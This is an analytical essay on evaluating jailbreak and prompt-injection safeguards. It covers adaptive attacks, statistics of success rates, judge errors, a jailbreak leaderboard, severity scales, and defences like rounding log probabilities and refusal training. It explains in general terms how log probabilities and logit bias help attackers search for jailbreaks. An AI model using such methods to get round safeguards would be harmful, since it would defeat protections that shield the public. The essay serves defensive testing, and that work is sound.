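A static suite of known jailbreak prompts takes little effort to run and lets different teams compare results, but it tends to make safeguards look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

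Some of these defences were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Two prompt-injection defences made the user's real task more prominent in the prompt. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adjusted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A jailbreak defence that added an optimised prompt failed against 98% of attacks by one method and 96% by another. The team also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of the two prompt-injection defences and 178 on the other.

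*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller but still large difference. The defences that did best on static tests had low attack success rates on those tests, but rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack.

The reason is partly arithmetic. A safeguard is only as strong as its result against the best attack available. If A is the set of all attacks within the attacker's means, and s(a) is the success rate of attack a, the number that matters is the maximum of s(a) over A. A static suite S contains only some of those attacks, so

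max over S of s(a) ≤ max over A of s(a)

and the suite can't overstate the risk, apart from errors by the judge and chance variation. It can understate it by any amount. The prompts in a public suite are also a poor sample of A, because they worked on earlier models and developers have had time to train on them or write filters for them. A high score may show only that the safeguard recognises those prompts.

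A static suite is therefore a good first test. It takes little effort to run, and a safeguard that fails it needs no further testing. A safeguard that passes should then face an adaptive attack, designed by people who know how the safeguard works. The attack should use every output that the safety claim assumes an attacker can see, including the top-k list. Some of the attackers should be human, since Nasr and colleagues found that people succeeded in every scenario of their competition.

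The 90% figures need careful interpretation. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether each defence worked at all, not how much computing power was needed to beat it. They also assumed that attackers who see scores get a value for every possible token, which is more than a top-20 list provides. Finally, they tested each defence alone, whereas a commercial service usually combines several.

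### Fix the budget, restarts and stopping rule

An attack that works once in 100 queries obtains an answer 63% of the time with a budget of 100 queries and 99% of the time with 500. Both figures are accurate, and a tester who chooses the budget after seeing the results can report either. The tester should set three things beforehand:

- the number of queries for each harmful request, counting failed ones;
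- the number of restarts, meaning fresh attempts from the beginning after an attack has stalled;
- the stopping rule, for example to stop at the first response the judge counts as harmful or when the queries run out.

The query budget has to be the same with and without log probabilities, which it wasn't in the 2024 study of adaptive attacks. Recording the query on which each attack first succeeded also helps, since this gives the success rate at every smaller budget without another test.

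Testers should let attackers reuse what worked on one request when they attack another, as a real attacker would. They should therefore keep two sets of requests, one for developing the attack and one that the attackers don't see until the final run. Otherwise an attack tuned to 50 particular requests could appear to work on requests in general.

### Record the model, the settings and the date

Testers should record enough detail for another team to repeat the test, or at least see why it can't. The record should include the exact model version, date, reasoning setting, temperature, system prompt, response length, active filters, number of tokens in the log-probability list, and the judge and its version. Testers should also keep the full responses so that someone can score them again with a better judge.

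Niloy and Rahaman set no random seed and didn't record the version of the software that ran their models, so another team may get different responses from the same prompts. Results also go out of date as providers update hosted models and attackers find new jailbreaks, and the AI Security Institute recommends that developers plan regular retests from the start.

### A worked case: the AI Security Leaderboard

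In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, launched a public ranking of how well companies' safeguards resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the flagship models of four companies (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5) were each tested for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field.

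The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In half of them the harmful purpose is plain, and in the other half the information itself is dangerous, whatever reason the user gives. The distinction matters because an attacker would leave the purpose out, turning a request for help getting a gun to shoot into a crowd into an ordinary question about getting a gun. The researchers also asked each model to classify the requests, and in all but one case the model either called the request harmful or blocked the question.

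The baseline was ten attempts at every plain request on each model, and a request counted as answered if any of the ten responses was harmful. Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Ten attempts are a better baseline than one, but a request that succeeds once in 100 attempts would still fail all ten about 90% of the time.

The attacks combined 67 known techniques, such as personas, fictional documents and encodings. Most came from public sources, and the team adapted them because providers tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. The team drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500.

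Running 1,500 combinations on 360 requests and four models would have taken over two million attempts, so the team screened them first, using a stopping rule fixed in advance. Each combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of all 72 in the field. The rule is sensible because, if requests succeed independently, a combination that works 75% of the time passes the first screen 97% of the time, while one that works 10% of the time passes about once in 200.

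| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

When the expert chose the combinations, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert did not tune the combinations to any particular model, so a skilled attacker who tuned them could probably do better.

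Costs are easier to understand than success rates, but they depend heavily on how they are calculated. The $58 is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field alone. Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable, taking into account that many successful combinations are near-copies of each other. By that measure, the cyber figure is $206, and Grok's weakest field is chemical requests, at $102. The four models rank in the same order by both measures.

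The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker using this toolkit would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists, not the price at which either model would break. Random search also found nothing against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on biological requests, and the figure there is nearly the same, $14,200, so it probably reflects the size of the test more than the strength of each safeguard. Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 draws is consistent with a rate of up to about three in 1,000, which could mean as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

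The leaderboard is most informative about the models that failed, because the team excluded attacks that adjust to the model's responses. These attacks cost too much to run on so many combinations, and the team acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the strongest models. Fable 5 had no universal jailbreak in this test, but Franco's adaptive text-only attacks obtained harmful answers from it on about 5% of requests. These results don't conflict. The leaderboard test looked for one technique that worked for a whole field, while Franco used other requests and judges and looked for a prompt for each request, which is enough for an attacker who wants a single answer.

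Fable 5's interface blocked every plain harmful request before the model generated anything. Because the leaderboard included no harmless requests, we can't tell from it whether the filter detects harmful requests very accurately or also blocks students' questions about chemistry.

The attacks also did not use log probabilities. This makes no difference for a request blocked before generation, because there are no response tokens to report on. It could matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose interface let through most of the plain requests about chemicals, explosives and radiological and nuclear material, leaving the model to refuse them. The team ran every model with reasoning at medium or above and describes a high setting as a conservative choice, since it generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. That is conservative for a finding that a model breaks, but for a finding that it resists the attacks,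 the careful choice is the weakest setting an attacker can select. Where OpenAI's models offer log probabilities at all, they mostly do so with reasoning switched off.

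## Reading the results of the test

The test produces a count, such as 2 harmful answers to 50 requests. Before using that count to evaluate a safeguard, testers need to work out how much of it could be due to chance, how many attempts each request got and how often the judge was wrong. They also need to read the answers, because an answer can look dangerous and still be useless to an attacker.

### How much chance can hide

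If an attack would succeed on a share p of all requests of a given kind, its chance of failing on all 50 requests in a test is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 5.8%, so 5.8% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate after 50 failures. When the attack fails on every request, dividing 3 by the number of requests approximates this bound (here, 6%). In the 2024 study of adaptive attacks, the material developed on GPT-4 never worked on Claude 3 Opus, but with 50 requests that result is compatible with success on up to 5.8% of similar ones.

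High rates are uncertain too. In the same study, the attack succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo on 48 of 50 requests, a rate of 96% with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 99%. If OpenAI had retrained the model and the attack had then succeeded on 44 of the 50, the fall to 88% would have been weak evidence of improvement.

The number of requests also limits the claims a tester can support. The previous section's example claim was that an attacker gets a harmful answer to fewer than 2% of the requests in the test set, which a tester can check by counting. To make the same claim about similar requests outside the set with 95% confidence, a developer needs a test of at least 149 requests with no successful attacks, or 236 with one. A test of 50 requests is too small to support that claim, even if every attack fails.

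When comparing a model with and without a safeguard, testers should report how many requests changed in each direction, because different changes can produce the same totals. Suppose the attack succeeds on 10 of 50 requests without the safeguard and on 5 with it. If five attacks stopped working and no new ones succeeded, all five changes went the same way, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If all ten stopped working but five others began to succeed, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

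These calculations treat the requests as a random sample, but people usually write or choose them by hand. An interval accounts for chance in the sampling, but it can't show whether the requests resemble what attackers ask for or whether a better attack exists. Headlines tend to omit such limits. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announces that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". The researchers' actual result was narrower. They had found no universal jailbreak for either model, and GPT-5.6 Sol had answered one of the plain harmful requests without any attack. Further down, FAR.AI more carefully describes its minimum standard for safeguards as a floor. Attackers can use publicly documented techniques to break a model that fails the standard, but a model that meets it may still be insecure.

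### A rate needs its number of attempts

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt becomes about 18% over 10 attempts and 87% over 100.

But testers can't always convert one of these numbers into another, because very different safeguards can have the same average of 2%. The table compares three such safeguards.

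| How the safeguard fails | Requests answered after 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| One request in ten succeeds 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One request in 50 always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A single attempt per request can't distinguish these safeguards, but an attacker who keeps trying would defeat the one in the top row almost completely and gain nothing by it against the one in the bottom row. A developer could fix the bottom one by finding the few requests that get through, but the top one is weak on every request. Testers can tell which kind of safeguard they have by plotting the success rate against the number of attempts.

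Repeating attempts doesn't make up for a small set of requests. If a tester tries 50 requests 20 times each and gets 1,000 refusals, that is weaker evidence than refusals to 1,000 different requests. If one request in 50 of this kind always succeeds, a random set of 50 will contain none of them 36% of the time, however often the tester repeats each one.

The number of attempts can change how far apart two models seem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, for prompt injection within 15 attacks. The success rate was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is 41 times as high. If every attack on a model had the same independent chance of success, the chance per attack would be about 0.16% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron, a ratio of more than 100. Under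 the same assumption, both success rates would approach 100% over thousands of attacks, and their ratio would approach 1. Gray Swan's figures can be interpreted because the number of attacks is reported with them.

### Correcting for the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error. It can count a harmless response as harmful, at a false-positive rate f, and it correctly identifies only a share t of the harmful responses, its true-positive rate. If the true success rate is π, the rate the judge reports is

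a = tπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the corrected rate:

π = (a − f) / (t − f)

If the judge gives a success rate of 20%, with a false positive rate f of 8% and a true positive rate t of 95%, the corrected rate is (20 − 8)/(95 − 8) = 12/87, or about 14%. Just over a third of the reported successes are therefore false positives.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of f and t, which the tester gets by having people label a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the judge's. If people label 50 responses as harmless and the judge calls four of them harmful, the estimate of f is 8%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. With 400 harmless responses and the same 8% estimate, the range for the corrected rate narrows to roughly 11% to 16%. If people can label only a few responses,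 the tester should probably have them label the ones the judge counted as successes, because when the success rate is low there are few enough to check them all.

A judge's error rate also varies with the model whose responses it scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-4 score all the responses and also read them all themselves. They found a significant number of false positives only on Claude 2.1, though they still list its success rate as 100%, with a footnote about the judge. GPT-4's false positive rate on the Llama responses would therefore have been too low an estimate of its rate on Claude 2.1.

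Repeated attempts make false positives much more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a request that the model refuses all 100 times has a 63% chance of counting as a success, assuming the errors are independent. In the benchmarking study by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, a language-model judge found at least one success in 100 plain attempts for half of the requests. Wrongly flagging one harmless response in 145 would be enough to produce that result even if no response were harmful. Some of the successes were probably real, but nobody can tell how many without reading them. An adaptive attack makes false positives more likely still, because it keeps changing the prompt until the judge reports a success, and so it can find the judge's mistakes as easily as the model's.

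Knight and colleagues gave their panel of judges separate questions for each harmful request, which they consider more reliable than general scoring instructions or searching for keywords. A judge that checks whether a response names a particular component has less room for error than one that decides whether the response seems dangerous. The panel can still mark a wrong answer as right if it lacks knowledge of the subject.

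### Harmful-looking answers and useful ones

A model can sound as if it is complying with a harmful request without giving any real help. It may give general remarks under confident headings, invent a procedure that wouldn't work, or repeat information easily found in a library. Most judges in the published tests would count at least some of these responses as successful attacks. They would be right if the developer wants the model never to adopt a helpful tone towards a would-be attacker. A developer worried about real attacks has to check whether the answer is correct and whether it gives the attacker something they didn't already have.

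Answering both questions requires experts, whose time costs far more than a model's. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used human investigators in a covert test of four consumer chatbots. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, all four refused at first, but each produced an attack plan within 12 hours of work. GAO called the plans viable in the title of its November 2026 report.

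The GAO's result is stronger evidence about each plan than a keyword match would be, but weaker evidence about how often attacks succeed. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, and the investigators randomly assigned only two chatbots to each of two scenarios. The test used models available in the spring of 2026. It shows that the investigators overcame the chatbots' refusals, but not how much closer this would bring someone to carrying out a plan, because a plan that experts consider viable on paper may still fail for someone without money, materials or skill.

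Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, takes usefulness into account. A technique gets less credit if it makes the model produce many outputs and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, since the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. The same reasoning applies to a test's success rate. If an attack gets 50 answers and five are correct, its success rate is 100% when judged by tone and 10% when judged by correctness. Both rates may overstate how useful the attack is to someone who can't recognise the correct answers.

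### Reading a low log probability

A tester with a top-k list may also see the log probability of a compliant opening. Suppose the most likely opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request has a log probability of −10, or one chance in 22,000. This is better evidence that the model will refuse than 100 refusals, which would be the usual result even if the model complied one time in 500. But it is evidence about only one opening after one prompt.

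The result also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allows, the gap between two log probabilities is half what it is at 1. If the refusal is nearly certain at a temperature of 1 and its only competitor has a log probability of −10, the competitor's probability rises to about one in 150 at a temperature of 2. With a real vocabulary the rise would be smaller, because many other tokens also become more likely, but a tester shouldn't assume that a result at one temperature holds at another.

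Log probabilities are most informative when the tester follows them through an attack. Suppose two safeguards both withstand all 500 queries in the budget, so the success rate is zero for each. On the first, the attack raised the log probability of a compliant opening from −12 to −3, a probability of about 5%, without getting a complete harmful answer. On the second, the log probability never rose above −11. A tester who recorded only successes and failures would miss that the attack was making progress against the first safeguard and might have succeeded with a somewhat larger budget.

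A high log probability for the target text is a reason to sample full responses, while a low one is reassuring only about the prompt tested. In the 2024 tests of Llama-3-Instruct-8B, the starting prompt failed on every request, but the attack succeeded on all of them when guided by log probabilities.

### The Fable 5 dispute

A success rate, even a carefully corrected one, doesn't measure how much a success matters. Two of Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026 over that question. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals, inside and outside the country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

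The cause was a jailbreak. Techzine reports that Amazon got Fable 5 to look for security holes by presenting a security exercise as ordinary code repair. Anthropic disagreed with the government's decision and called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It argued mainly that less capable models, including the open-source Kimi K2.7, could find the same holes, so an attacker who broke Fable 5's safeguard in this way gained nothing new. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor but admitted that it knew few of the specifics.

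The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. That percentage comes from a static test of one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop an attacker who adapts. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which Anthropic knowingly accepted when it widened what it calls the safety margin.

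The argument about the baseline holds for the vulnerabilities that testers had found so far. But a jailbreak that gets a model to analyze code in easy examples might also work on hard ones, where Fable 5 is better than Kimi K2.7. To find out, a tester would have to try the same technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find.

### Two scales for severity

Two days after the controls ended, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for grading such findings. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker can find it. They add the scores to get a provisional level, which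 they can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have scored highly if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, so a severity score should include the date of the assessment.

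On this scale, the technique Amazon reported would probably score at or near zero, which would benefit the company that wrote the scale. Techzine warned that rules drafted by Anthropic could lock in its advantages, and noted that OpenAI was not among the partners working on them.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's members already use thresholds to decide when a model needs additional safeguards, and its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers add them when a model could otherwise enable serious harm. The new framework grades what happens when someone gets past such safeguards in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components,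 each scored from 0 to 3, and all four have a close equivalent in Anthropic's draft.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
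| Ease of deployment | Highly skilled people have to steer it | A novice can use it, with little effort, to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes very heavy spending on model use, elevated access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The rating adds scores for severity (gain and scope) and likelihood (the two kinds of ease), and the total falls on a scale from low to critical. Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. A jailbreak that restores a model's full offensive abilities across many tasks, but that only experts can find and run, would score 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6. A public trick that gives novices slightly more than they could get elsewhere might score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which presumably limits such reversals.

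The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then. It considers a jailbreak rated zero a matter for ordinary security practice, though not necessarily harmless. The ratings also describe a technique, but the damage depends on where someone uses it. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. The same jailbreak is worse in an agent that can read customer records than in a chatbot that can only reply, so a tester assessing a particular product has to consider what a jailbreak could do there as well as either score.

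### Where access and cost enter the score

Neither scale has a separate component for what the attacker can see, so scoring an attack that uses log probabilities takes some interpretation. Log probabilities fit most naturally under ease of discovery, where the Forum already counts elevated access and heavy spending. If any customer can request the top-20 log probabilities, using them is not elevated access, and an attack that needs them shouldn't score lower for that reason. If only testers can see the values, the attack should score 0 until someone finds another way to carry it out.

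Cost needs the same care, because an attack can use many queries but little money. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers used about 660,000 queries but cost only around $330. It also relied on accounts that were exempt from bans, and for that reason it would seem to score 0. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5, at an average of $58, needed no such exemption. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the building blocks of some of them came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. Those jailbreaks would score much higher for discovery, perhaps a 2, though an exact search for the finished combinations might find nothing.

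An attacker may need log probabilities to find a jailbreak but not to use it. If the search produces a prompt that works for many requests, one person with access to log probabilities can find it and pass it to thousands of people who see only text. Its discovery score rises from low to 3 on the day someone publishes it, while its deployment score was already high. If the attacker has to repeat the search for every new request, each user also needs log probabilities and enough queries to run the search, and the deployment score should be lower. A report on a jailbreak that used log probabilities should therefore state whether the finished prompt works with text alone, and on how many requests that were not part of the search. If it works with text alone, removing log probabilities from the interface would make the next such prompt harder to find but would not stop the one already in circulation.

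## Choosing what to change: the interface, the model and the safeguards around it

A developer whose safeguard fails a test can change what the interface returns, retrain the model, or adjust the safeguards around it. Comparing attack success rates at each level of access can help the developer choose. Suppose attackers who see only text succeed on 30% of harmful requests, and attackers who also see a top-k list of log probabilities succeed on 32%. Hiding the list would lower the success rate by only about two points, so the developer should work on the model or its filters. If the rates were 2% and 32%, the list would account for most of the successes, and restricting it would quickly reduce the risk while slower work continued.

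### Shortening the list

A shorter list of log probabilities hides the less likely openings but still reveals their combined probability, because all the probabilities add up to 1. For example, an interface might return a value only for the chosen token. If the first word of a refusal has a log probability of −0.0001, all other openings have a combined probability of about 0.0001. If a reworded prompt moves the value to −0.01, that combined probability rises to about 0.01, a hundred times as much. The attacker can't tell whether the increase went to compliant openings or to differently worded refusals, but they know the original refusal has become less likely.

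Published attacks suggest that shortening the list of log probabilities helps only a little. In the 2024 study of adaptive attacks, a limit of 20 tokens was a minor obstacle, and the attack in *JULI* still worked with five. A shorter list has little effect on honest users unless they sort text into more categories than the list has entries.

A short list of log probabilities protects even less if customers can change its values with logit bias. Carlini and colleagues considered an interface that returned only the top token's log probability and let customers lower other tokens' logits by exactly 1. Lowering one token's logit makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the rise shows how likely the lowered token was. Their method needed about one query for each value.

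A provider can close this gap by returning the log probabilities from before the bias is applied, as OpenAI has done since March 2024, or by rejecting requests that use both logit bias and log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens the model may not produce. That would stop their attack but do little against jailbreaks, because a customer could put the opening words of a refusal on the list.

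### Noise and rounding

A provider can also make the log probabilities less exact by adding a random error to each one, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The average of n repeated readings then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so an attacker can estimate the true value more closely by repeating the query and averaging the results.

With noise of σ = 2 added to each log probability, an attacker comparing two prompts with true values of −10 and −8 would rank them wrongly 24% of the time from one reading each. Averaging 16 readings of each would reduce that to about 0.2%. The noise that forces the attacker to send 16 queries per prompt instead of one would also make clear classifications less reliable for honest users. In the headline-classification example from OpenAI's guide, where "Art" led "Sports" by 4.2 in log probability, it would put "Sports" ahead about one time in 15.

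The provider could instead calculate the error from the prompt, so that repeating a query returns the same error and reveals nothing new. An attacker could still average over small variations of a prompt, though less accurately, because each variation also changes the true value.

Fixed rounding has the same advantage, since an attacker who repeats a query always gets the same rounded number. The information it hides depends on whether the provider rounds the log probability or the probability.

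| Log probability | Probability | Log probability to the nearest whole number | Probability to the nearest whole percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 ("Art") | 0.972 | 0 | 97% |
| −4.27 ("Sports") | 0.014 | −4 | 1% |
| −6 | 0.0025 | −6 | 0% |
| −8 | 0.00034 | −8 | 0% |
| −9.6 | 0.000068 | −10 | 0% |
| −10 | 0.000045 | −10 | 0% |

Rounding the log probability to a whole number hides the small improvement from −10 to −9.6 but shows the larger one from −10 to −8. It also makes the output less useful to honest users, because the log probabilities of 97% and 70% both round to 0. Rounding the probability to a whole percent keeps nearly everything the developer sorting headlines needs. It also hides the probability of any opening below 0.5%, where log probabilities give an attacker the greatest advantage over sampling. At 0.5%, an attacker who sees only text needs about 600 samples for a 95% chance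 of seeing the opening at least once.

The provider would also have to drop tokens that round to 0% from the list, because their order would still show which ones were becoming more likely. Rounding to a whole percent would cause problems for people who add up log probabilities over long responses and for researchers who study unlikely outputs. Anyone planning to rely on rounding should first try attacking the rounded interface, since the case for it here is only arithmetic.

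Adding noise before rounding undoes the protection that rounding provides. If the true log probability is −10.4 and the provider rounds to whole numbers, the answer without noise is always −10. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5, the answer is sometimes −11 and sometimes −9, and the average of many answers settles within about 0.003 of −10.4. Natural variation between identical queries has the same effect near the edge of a rounding step. This variation matters much less when the provider rounds probabilities to a whole percent, because a probability of 0.00034 would have to rise about 15-fold before it rounded to 1%.

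### Withholding log probabilities

A provider can stop returning log probabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, or return them only to accounts it has checked. Either change forces most attackers to go back to counting responses. They can still prepare an attack on another model and use it on the provider's, which worked on several Claude models in 2024. A customer who can set logit bias can also still infer the log probabilities slowly from the text.

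Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough outputs to extract the structure of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $410 with log probabilities, under ideal conditions, and $16,384 without them. They warn against relying on that difference, because their faster method reduces the number of queries needed after the initial collection.

Vetting accounts keeps log probabilities available for research, but the provider decides who may examine its models. A vetted user can also share a jailbreak or lose control of the account. Anthropic is taking a similar approach with its safeguards. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it is developing "trusted access pathways" for biologists whose legitimate work its filters block.

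### What outside checks lose

Without log probabilities, honest users would lose confidence scores and a cheap way to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. Chauvin and colleagues compared a check that read log probabilities with two text-based checks. The text-based checks cost more than a thousand times as much and detected fewer changes.

Users have reasons to want such a check. Fortune (2026) reported that developers had complained earlier in the year that Anthropic's quiet changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, had made it worse. In June, after criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic also agreed to make visible some Fable 5 safeguards that affect work on frontier language models, and apologised for its original choice.

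Finlayson and colleagues argue for keeping access because each model's complete outputs have a pattern that works like a signature. A company could use it to check whether a rival was serving a stolen copy of its model, and an auditor could check whether a supposedly proprietary model was really an open one whose licence forbids commercial use. A match is strong evidence of copying, but a mismatch doesn't rule it out, since a little extra training changes the signature. They conclude that the benefits to customers outweigh any known harm to providers, and that providers don't need to change their interfaces in response to the findings.

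That conclusion is weaker for jailbreaks, because the harms they weighed were mainly model theft and exposed hidden prompts. Their signature also needs complete outputs, which are no longer easy to get from OpenAI's interface. The short list of log probabilities it still returns is enough for a check like Chauvin and colleagues'. A provider could therefore return exact log probabilities for a published set of harmless prompts and rounded ones for everything else. But a dishonest provider could recognise the published prompts and send them to the old model.

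### Is withholding a number only secrecy?

Withholding log probabilities hides a weakness without repairing it. The model is just as likely to comply as before, and a later update might expose the values again. Attackers can also estimate large probabilities by sampling, or work on an open-weight model. A developer therefore shouldn't count hidden log probabilities as evidence that a model refuses reliably.

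Defenders of withholding log probabilities can argue that many security measures make attacks harder without preventing them. Anthropic says that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and defends its classifiers partly because they make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". Withholding log probabilities has a similar effect on some attacks, because an attacker without them may need tens of thousands of samples to see an unlikely response opening even once. The samples cost little, but each one adds a request to the provider's records.

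The reply is convincing only if someone or something examines those records. Forcing an attacker to send more cheap requests helps a provider little if it neither limits nor monitors its accounts, and much more if it does both. The decision to withhold log probabilities therefore depends partly on the safeguards around the model.

### Making refusals last longer

Interface changes don't protect a model whose weights are public, but training can. The most direct way to fix shallow safety training is to teach the model to recover after starting a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their version continued harmful answers about a fifteenth as often as the original.

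Training a model to refuse even after it has begun to comply makes the log probabilities at the first token less useful to an attacker, because a likely compliant opening no longer means the model is likely to answer. The attacker can use the log probabilities at later positions to see where the model starts to refuse, but then has to make a longer stretch of text likely.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried to make refusals depend on more of the network. They identified the neurons that refusals relied on most, switched them off a few at a time while training the model to refuse without them, and then switched them back on. On four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the average success rate of ten kinds of disguised prompt fell from 42–69% to 13–33%.

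A comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows that training methods can affect responses to harmless requests differently. Deep Refusal trains a model to withstand attacks that remove the internal pattern linked to refusal, and Circuit Breaker trains it to divert internal activations that lead towards harmful answers.

| Further training | Average success of ten kinds of disguised prompt | Harmless prompts refused, out of 100 |
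|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 5 |
| Deep Refusal | 21.8% | 48 |
| Circuit Breaker | 16.1% | 4 |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method | 17.8% | 1 |

Deep Refusal more than halved the success rate but made the model refuse almost half of the harmless prompts. Circuit Breaker did slightly better than the new method on disguised prompts but gave little protection against one attack that switches off neurons. It lowered that attack's average harmfulness score only from 0.84 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new method lowered it to 0.03.

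The count of one refusal in 100 harmless prompts is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts came from a public set of 250 and the researchers had used the other 150 in training. General ability changed little, with no score on five tests falling by more than 3.7 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points.

The method also remained effective against an attacker who had the weights and switched off up to three times as many neurons as usual. The average harmfulness score reached 0.25 to 0.39 on the four models, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for the original models under the usual attack. However, the disguised prompts were fixed in advance, and none of the attacks used log probabilities to improve a prompt. A developer would need to test an attack that does before claiming that the training protects a model that exposes its top-k log probabilities.

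### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model during development and training it to refuse the prompts that worked. It can be very effective against those prompts and similar ones, but the model may learn only what those attacks look like and stay vulnerable to others. R2D2, a model trained this way, was still vulnerable to a prompt written specifically for it.

Developers should keep some kinds of attack out of the training data and use them only for testing. If the interface returns log probabilities, the tests should include attacks guided by them, because those attacks find prompts close to the point where a particular model stops refusing. Each round of training moves that point, so an attacker may find a new weakness elsewhere. Developers should search for new attacks before and after each round and compare the best attack from each search.

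### Classifiers around the model

A separate classifier can block a harmful response that the model would have given. Its decisions don't appear in the model's log probabilities, so an attacker can bring the log probability of a compliant opening close to 0 and still receive nothing useful.

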